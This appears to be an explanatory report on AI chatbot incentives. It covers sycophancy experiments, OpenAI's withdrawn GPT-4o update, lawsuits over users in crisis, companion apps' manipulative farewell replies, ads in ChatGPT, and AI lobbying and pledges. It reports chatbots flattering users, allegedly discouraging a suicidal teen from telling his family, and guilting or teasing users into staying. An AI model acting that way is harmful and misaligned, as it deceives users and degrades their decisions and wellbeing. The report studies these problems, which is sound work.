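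But the size of these effects depends heavily on the comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, give the instructions for the chatbots that discussed real conflicts. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the disapproving chatbot must sometimes have been unfair, and people who disliked it weren't necessarily rejecting the truth.

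The imagined disputes avoid part of this problem, because their disapproving replies matched the forum's verdict. People still rated the approving replies higher, but they were judging behaviour that wasn't their own. No experiment included a neutral adviser because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

### Flattering advice that still improved decisions

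Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether flattery makes people's decisions more extreme. In March 2026, about 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much to send to a stranger. Most tasks involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one that was also told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

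The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning and 38% opposed it. In the extra-sycophantic version, 77% were supportive.

To measure the effect on decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher choice, such as sending the stranger more money, with people who leaned towards a lower one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how much people's choices vary.) The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.11 and raised the second group's by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by about 0.22, or roughly a fifth. If flattery had pushed people further in the direction they were already leaning, the gap would have widened.

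Few experts expected this. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

The likely explanation is that a few good counterarguments matter more than a larger number of arguments the user has already thought of. Someone who leans towards buying shares probably knows that shares tend to rise, but may not have considered what happens if they need the money next year. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

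Making the chatbot extra sycophantic removed most of its effect on the gap. The gap was then only 0.03 smaller than without any chatbot, too little to distinguish from zero. This version also seemed to reduce errors less than the ordinary one, although it made people more certain of their answers. A developer could therefore sell customers more confidence, which they notice, while helping them less.

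Even so, participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the extra-sycophantic one again, though the evidence for this difference is weak. The choice of model mattered more. People rated the newer model, GPT-5.2, as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were more than five percentage points more likely to choose it again. In these tasks, a developer would have gained more from a better model than from adding or avoiding extra flattery.

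Conlon and Schwardmann also counted the arguments in 54 other models' first replies to the same 60 opening messages, and found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024. Even if the small increase they measured is real, at that rate models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version that participants liked less.

However, this comparison of models covers only economic decisions, and most of the replies came directly from the models rather than from the apps people use. The researchers found no arguments on either side in about a quarter of the cases and counted these as balanced, which could hide some differences between models.

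### Why the findings differ

In both studies, the more flattering chatbot left people more attached to their original view. Only Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether AI advice makes people more stubborn overall, because only they included people who didn't talk to a chatbot. The other study therefore can't confirm or contradict their result on this question, although the two seem to disagree.

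The results from the real conflicts show why that group matters. They imply that, on a seven-point scale of how right people felt, the average was about 4.2 with the disapproving chatbot and 5.2 with the approving one. Depending on how people would have answered without a chatbot, the difference could come entirely from approval making them feel more right, entirely from disapproval making them doubt themselves, or from some of each.

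The findings about preferences also depend on which chatbots people could compare. Two further studies help here, because they included versions between open disapproval and extra flattery:

| Study | Versions compared | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving, disapproving | The approving one |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic | The ordinary one, on average satisfaction and trust |
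| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | The sycophantic one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, extra sycophantic | The ordinary one, by a small margin |

Three of the four studies fit a pattern in which people dislike a chatbot that keeps disagreeing with them, like a moderately agreeable one, and gain little from further flattery. In Naveed and Fain's study, average satisfaction was 4.41 with the ordinary version and 3.76 with the objective one, and trust was 4.26 and 3.73 respectively. In 13.9% of discussions, the objective version made people less confident, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. Some of that doubt may have been healthy, but a developer that sold the objective version would have had less satisfied customers.

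Conlon and Schwardmann's results are good evidence that customers won't push developers to keep increasing flattery. But they didn't test a version that was less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, so their results don't show that a developer could reduce flattery without losing customers. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that doing so might lose some. The market could settle at a level of flattery that suits users but is still too high for the people around them.

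The remaining study doesn't fit the pattern as well, because people preferred the sycophantic chatbot even though they could choose a neutral one. The type of conversation may explain this. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot felt understood, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Agreement is part of what someone wants from a chatbot when they want to feel understood, but it is of little use to someone who earns a bonus for estimating a tax bill correctly.

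People also have more to protect in a personal conflict. Admitting fault in a quarrel with a friend hurts, while someone who has just read about a savings task has no reason to be embarrassed about changing their mind. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral tasks and others, which is some evidence against this explanation. But sharing money with a stranger doesn't require people to defend their past behaviour, and the researchers accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or pride is involved.

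Both studies suggest that the content of a reply matters more than its tone. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than compliments did. If so, a developer that removes the compliments from its chatbot will make it sound more honest but won't fix the main problem, that it leaves out what the user hasn't considered.

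### What happens after months of use?

Both studies measured the effects of brief conversations. Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed one dispute, and the median participant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment finished all ten tasks in an hour. Few had time to find out whether the advice was good, so the experiments can't show whether customers eventually punish a chatbot that misled them.

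Longer use could make flattery less or more profitable. People might learn to discount praise from a chatbot that praises everyone, or come to rely on it and stop asking friends who would disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap in choices more among people who used AI at least once a week. Experience may have helped them, but frequent users may also differ from other people in other ways.

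Participants also didn't have to decide which chatbot to keep paying for. In the earlier example of an unwelcome correct answer, honesty lost money because it made a customer one percentage point more likely to leave. A 13% higher rating for "likely to use again" can't be converted into a change in the share of customers who leave, because people often don't do what they say they will. Conlon and Schwardmann came closer by letting some participants' choices determine which chatbot they got next, but those choices applied to only one more conversation. Developers can measure the effect directly by giving different versions of a chatbot to different customers and counting how many are still using it months later. Outside researchers would need the companies' help to do this.

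## What have AI companies done when engagement and honesty conflicted?

In April 2025, OpenAI briefly tested a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on some users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. The company withdrew it within days because it was far too flattering.

### OpenAI's explanation

The following week, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using the chatbot each week.

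OpenAI gave a more detailed account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several criteria, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

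An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal rates a flattering answer one point lower than a plain one, while user feedback rates it two points higher. If feedback makes up a share w of the total score, the flattering answer's advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Training discourages flattery when feedback counts for less than a third of the score and rewards it when feedback counts for more. Several small changes can together raise feedback's share above a third, even if each would be harmless alone.

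The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release, but none of the evaluations the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it responded well.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

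These admissions are credible because they embarrass the company that made them. But neither account gives figures for how much users preferred the update or how often they came back to it. OpenAI says only that such tests measure "usage patterns", among other things.

### What employees told reporters

Some of the missing detail comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and some anonymously.

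OpenAI had built many candidate versions of the update. Four employees said that users were more likely to return daily to the one it chose, which staff called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but OpenAI gave more weight to the return rate. If this is right, OpenAI could produce a model that flattered people without telling it to, by building several versions and keeping the one that people came back to.

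The rollback also did less than it seemed to. OpenAI said the restored version gave more balanced responses, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was one of the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

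In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI told the reporters that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. This is a fair point, since people do return to useful products, and a target for daily users doesn't prove that a company wants to manipulate anyone. However, HH shows that flattery can also increase how many people return.

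OpenAI has also disappointed users who wanted more warmth. Protests had once led the company to keep GPT-4o, but it later scheduled the model's retirement for 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that users protested again. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users used the model every day, so OpenAI risked little business by retiring it.

### What users noticed

Users were divided about sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. They estimate that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, and 10.0% expressed positive ones. The figures are rough because software produced them by matching words, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit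 aren't typical customers.

Some critics tested the chatbot. One fed it weak startup ideas and found it approved of them all. Others reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, or put the same question to a competitor's chatbot. About 8% of the discussions were about custom instructions to reduce sycophancy, and some people switched to another company's product. Many believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep them using it.

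Such tests let customers judge some of the quality otherwise hidden from them, but only if they are already suspicious. Another user believed ChatGPT's praise for a project, then gave up on it after learning how readily the chatbot flatters people.

Supporters included people dealing with trauma or isolation, some of whom credited ChatGPT's validation with saving their lives. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing all sycophancy may be a mistake. But a chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing with a false belief, and counting words can't distinguish comfort from that kind of agreement.

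### Crises and lawsuits

The most serious accusations concern people in crisis. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested calling a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions shortly before his death. His parents filed a wrongful-death lawsuit in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

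By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. These suits are allegations, and whether developers' products caused such harm is a separate question from whether the law makes developers pay for it.

The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and some of them would have had a crisis anyway, so these cases don't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This figure helps estimate how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure how many became ill because of the chatbot.

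OpenAI was slow to see the scale of the problem because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. It wouldn't have seen the problem in its usage figures either, because a company that judges success by daily use would count its heaviest users as successes. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since people who were already struggling may have used it more.

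### Guilt and curiosity when users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, depend even more on users' attachment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or refusing to let them go.

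They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Only the replies came from real products, although the paper's abstract describes "real farewells".

To measure the effect on real people, the researchers had 1,161 participants chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table shows the averages, with both ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

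| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
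| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

De Freitas and colleagues report up to a 14-fold increase in engagement, which is roughly the increase in messages after the hint. Time spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. In another experiment, the hint made people more curious than a neutral goodbye did, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing more, so greater enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

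Some of these replies look like bad business even for a company that cares only about profit. With the invented figures from earlier, an app funded by advertising earns $0.20 per extra hour after computing costs, so the 47 extra seconds from grabbing the user's arm are worth about a quarter of a cent. If a customer is worth $100, this reply loses money if it drives away even one user in 38,000. A 28-point rise in people's intention to leave probably means that it drives away more users than that.

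The hint is more worrying because it kept people longest and did the company no clear harm. Participants found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they weren't more inclined to leave or complain. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity has less effect when people see an intent to manipulate them, which gives a company a reason to keep the tactic subtle.

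The audit can't show whether anyone designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular fictional characters, and some of the clinginess may have been part of the role. Either way, a company that judges its app by how long people stay has little reason to remove clingy replies.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives developers of general-purpose chatbots a similar interest in longer conversations. Microsoft, Google and Perplexity had already put ads in AI search products when OpenAI announced its own advertising plans in January 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI had declared a "code red" and postponed advertising to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land.

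Ads began to appear in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that by 21 October the ad service covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. Only the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan carry ads.

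OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels ads as sponsored and displays them separately from the answers. It matches ads to the conversation, the user's past chats and her past interactions with ads, but advertisers can't see her chats. At launch, OpenAI also excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from topics such as health and politics.

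If OpenAI keeps this promise, advertisers can't pay to have ChatGPT praise a bad product. This removes one of the strongest reasons to deceive customers, but not the reason to prolong conversations.

OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in March and wrote in August that its measures of trust had "remained strong". But these are the company's own measures of how users feel about ChatGPT, and they don't show whether its answers have changed. Fastline Marketing Group's *Understanding the difference between a policy commitment and a technical guarantee* argues that outsiders can't verify the promise because there is no public audit or third-party review. This is weak evidence, since it comes from an undated article by a marketing firm.

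Researchers could run a partial test without OpenAI's help by asking ChatGPT the same questions about products before and after a company starts advertising, and counting how often it recommends that company. This would catch an obvious bias, but a small one could be hard to distinguish from the effects of model updates.

Separating ads from answers may also become harder. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. OpenAI also wants businesses to reach consumers in "more native ways" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries*, 2026). If a seller's agent answers a customer's questions, the answers are themselves advertisements. Even if a clear label identified the agent as the seller's, the customer would still have to judge whether its answers were true.

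Anthropic has kept its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, according to *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*, a blog post by the software company Stands. A developer that refuses ads gives up revenue, perhaps partly to win customers' trust. But refusing costs less for a developer that earns most of its money from subscriptions and business customers, and the developer can still introduce ads later.

### What reputation misses

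Reputation constrains these companies. Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw, within days, a model version that its own tests had favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of no clear rise in sycophancy across 54 models since 2024 is also consistent with this constraint.

But reputation corrects companies best when customers notice a fault and can show it to others. When GPT-4o said a "soggy cereal cafe" had business potential, anyone could see the problem. A person who slowly loses touch with reality does so in private, and may praise the chatbot while it happens. Companion apps can keep users chatting after they say goodbye by dropping hints that the users barely resent.

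Outsiders also can't see how a company chooses between versions of a model. To judge that choice, they would need to know how often users returned to each version the company tested, how much weight user feedback had in training, and whether advertising revenue affected which version it released. Without this information, even a kept promise about ads is hard to interpret, because a company could prevent advertisers from influencing any answer and still choose the version whose conversations lasted longest.

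## Do concentrated interests outweigh the public in AI politics?

Voters could elect people who would make AI companies disclose such information or take more care. Polls show that most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but the federal government has imposed few. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) offers a general explanation for such outcomes. A few parties that each have a large stake (concentrated interests) organise more easily than many people who each have a small one (diffuse interests), even if the larger group has more to lose in total.

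### Five firms against 200 million people

Suppose Congress is considering a rule that would be worth $1 billion to five AI firms, or $200 million to each. It would cost 200 million people $10 each, or $2 billion altogether, so the country would be $1 billion worse off.

A $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That is worth

20% × $200 million = $40 million

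to each firm, so any of them would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. If the campaign cost $60 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but the five could split the bill at $12 million each. With only five of them, they would notice if one didn't pay.

Suppose the public could lower the rule's chance of adoption by 20 points with a $20 million campaign of its own. The campaign would cost each person 10 cents and be worth $2 to them. But one person's 10 cents pays for a 200-millionth of the campaign and earns that person about a millionth of a cent, so nobody has a financial reason to contribute. Most people won't even learn about the rule, because the hour it would take to read about it is worth more to them than the $10 at stake.

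Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem with selective incentives, which are rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors. A motoring club can lobby for better roads because people join it for the breakdown service. Political donors also have a selective incentive if their money gets them meetings with lawmakers.

Other researchers have found exceptions to the theory. Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver pointed out that a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cares enough to pay for the campaign on their own. Gunnar Trumbull argued that retirees, patients and consumers have often won political fights, partly because people trust them more than they trust companies.

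### Lobbying in Washington

Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington in First Half*. Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. Meta spent the most that quarter, at nearly $6 million. These totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

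In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying in Washington, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog group's total, but the three filings add up to $5.8 million. These amounts were records for all three companies, but tiny compared with what is at stake. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, so its lobbying would pay for itself if it raised the company's value by about one part in a million.

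Lobbying filings don't show whether the lobbying worked or which side a company was on, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Money Anthropic spends asking for a stricter rule looks the same in the filings as money another company spends fighting it.

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, believes lobbying has led the federal government to rely on soft signals instead of enforceable rules, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). But she also told the Financial Times that the industry had clearly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws. The effect she attributes to lobbying is plausible but hard to prove, because President Trump also opposes slowing AI down for fear that China will gain an advantage.

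### The 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. There were two main networks:

- Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposed New York's AI safety bill as part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress and help China, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
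- Public First wants stricter rules. It had raised $80 million by the time of Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, half of it from Anthropic.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both sides therefore had money in these two networks, although one safety campaigner told reporters in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. However, Leading the Future's donors spent far more on politics in general. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans.

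The next table shows some of the races. The figure for Wiener comes from UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and the others come from NDTV Profit and Miller and colleagues.

| Candidate | Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | House primary, New York | $8 million against him (Leading the Future), $15 million for him (Public First) | Lost |
| Darline Graham | Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her (groups linked to Leading the Future) | Lost |
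| Byron Donalds | Governor, Florida | Over $2 million for him (Leading the Future) | Won |
| Scott Wiener | House, California | $3 million to a committee supporting him (Public First) | Won |
| Valerie Foushee | House primary, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her (Public First) | Won |

When NDTV Profit published its report, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, and two races were undecided. Of the 17 backed by Public First, 10 had won. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two largest AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Supporting a certain winner doesn't change who holds the seat, though it can still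 give the donor access to the lawmaker.

Money can also scare other politicians. Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety law, said after losing that the industry had set out to make an example of him. Leading the Future helped to defeat him, but the nomination went to Micah Lasher. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law without facing the same attacks, WYSU (2026) reported.

There is little sign that the threat worked more widely. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the work on AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation despite the $2 million. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

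Still, blocking a law takes less influence than passing one. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 of 100 votes, and then avoid a presidential veto. If it has a 70% chance at each of these three stages, its overall chance is about 34%. An opponent who halves its chance at one stage halves the overall chance, to 17%. This helps Leading the Future, which can succeed with a few well-placed allies, more than Public First, which needs a majority at almost every stage.

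### What voters want and how much they care

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. Asked what regulation should prioritise, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose innovation.

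But people don't want to stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another September poll, in which most respondents said the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. Slowing down while staying ahead is hard unless China slows down too, and the polls don't show which goal people would give up first.

A majority in a poll doesn't necessarily have much influence either. HR NEWS notes that voters don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote. This fits Olson's theory, since politicians can safely ignore an opinion if doing so won't lose them votes. Voters also couldn't easily change AI policy by voting, because 39% of the adults in Labow's report trusted neither party to handle it well.

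Data centres are different because they can raise nearby residents' electricity bills, so each resident has a larger stake and can easily see who is responsible. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. The backlash may make politicians more willing to regulate AI in general, but people who vote against a data centre don't necessarily want better safety tests.

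### Why would a company ask for rules?

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Anthropic also pays for campaigns for stricter rules. Both actions conflict with Olson's prediction that companies will resist rules that cost them money. In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging California's governor to approve a safety bill that Wiener had written and OpenAI opposed. The governor vetoed the bill, but California later passed a different AI safety law.

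The state laws are the easiest of these facts to explain. A politician can have a selective incentive to help a diffuse group, because writing a popular law is good for her career. Rutinel, for example, made his work on AI laws central to his campaign for Congress. Marwell and Oliver's point about large groups also helps explain Public First, since a few wealthy donors and one company paid for most of what millions of voters say they want.

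Some executives may also be motivated by a sincere belief that AI could kill a great many people, including themselves. Anthropic has supported this view with tens of millions of dollars, and the rules it asks for would apply to its own models.

Companies may also want relief from a race that none of them can leave on its own. In the earlier two-firm example, both firms would gain from a ban at a 30% risk of catastrophe, but neither would stop while the other kept racing. Infobae reports that OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. Such protection could help companies warn each other about dangers, but also help them avoid competing for customers.

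Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose a safety audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million.

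David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California law the company had supported exempts smaller developers, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply is a good answer to the worry about audit costs, at least for that law.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can't recall a model or see who is using it, so a rule that required either could amount to a ban, even for large developers. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that AI companies have lobbied on whether developers should release parameters. A company that sells access to a closed model would gain if these competitors disappeared. But a dangerous model is harder to control once anyone can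 download it, so a company that cares only about safety might support the same rule.

These motives can coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales suited both Baptists, who objected to the sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who gained when legal shops had to close. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the independent researcher Molly White says that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That may be true even if both companies believe what they say.

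Evidence about which rules a company supports would help to separate the motives:

| Proposed rule | If the company is sincerely concerned | If it wants relief from the race | If it wants to burden smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits only the largest developers, including the company | Supports it | Supports it | Opposes it |
| Makes the company safer but lets its main rivals speed ahead | May support it | Opposes it | Opposes it |
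| Costs small developers a lot and barely improves safety | Opposes it | Has no reason to support it | Supports it |

Anthropic's support for a law that exempts smaller developers is evidence against the idea that it mainly wants to burden them. But we can't tell from this support whether Anthropic is sincerely concerned about safety or wants relief from competitive pressure. We couldn't tell from its refusal to stop development unilaterally either, because in Polborn's model a developer that slows down alone makes nobody safer, so even a sincere one might continue.

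The best evidence would be the changes to bills that companies request in private, since lobbying filings list only the topics. Researchers could also check whether a company's position changes with its place in the market. If it asked for strict limits while behind and opposed them once ahead, commercial advantage would be the more likely motive.

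## Can developers bind themselves through pledges and contracts?

Developers can hold back without a law if each gains more from shared restraint than from racing and can tell whether the others are holding back too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

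### When self-interest is enough

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-maximising firms would restrain themselves. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero up to a maximum speed, and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed fraction of the maximum speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, but only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call it "pacing" when a firm advances exactly as fast as the threshold.

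Suppose, for example, that a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 40% and lowers its rival's by 30%, and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 10% a year. If both keep to the threshold's speed, it grows by 5%. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so the firms prefer it if the yearly risk of disaster above the threshold is less than 5%.

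Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival is racing to catch up. If the leader paces, it gives up half of the 40% growth that comes from its own progress, while the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It will make that sacrifice only if the risk is above 20% a year. In symbols, the two cutoffs are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

where g is the speed of the threshold as a fraction of the maximum, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, and β is the loss from its rival's.

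| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, and pacing can't last |
| 5% to 20% | They both pace or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | Pacing is stable, and endless racing isn't |

The top row is the most worrying for everyone else. At a risk of 4% a year, ten years of racing above the threshold carries a 33% chance of disaster, and both firms still prefer to race, since they count only their own lost profits. No pledge or contract between the two would help, because neither wants one.

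In the middle row, both firms earn more by pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever once the other starts racing. This threat keeps both firms pacing, and it is believable because a firm whose rival is racing would want to race anyway.

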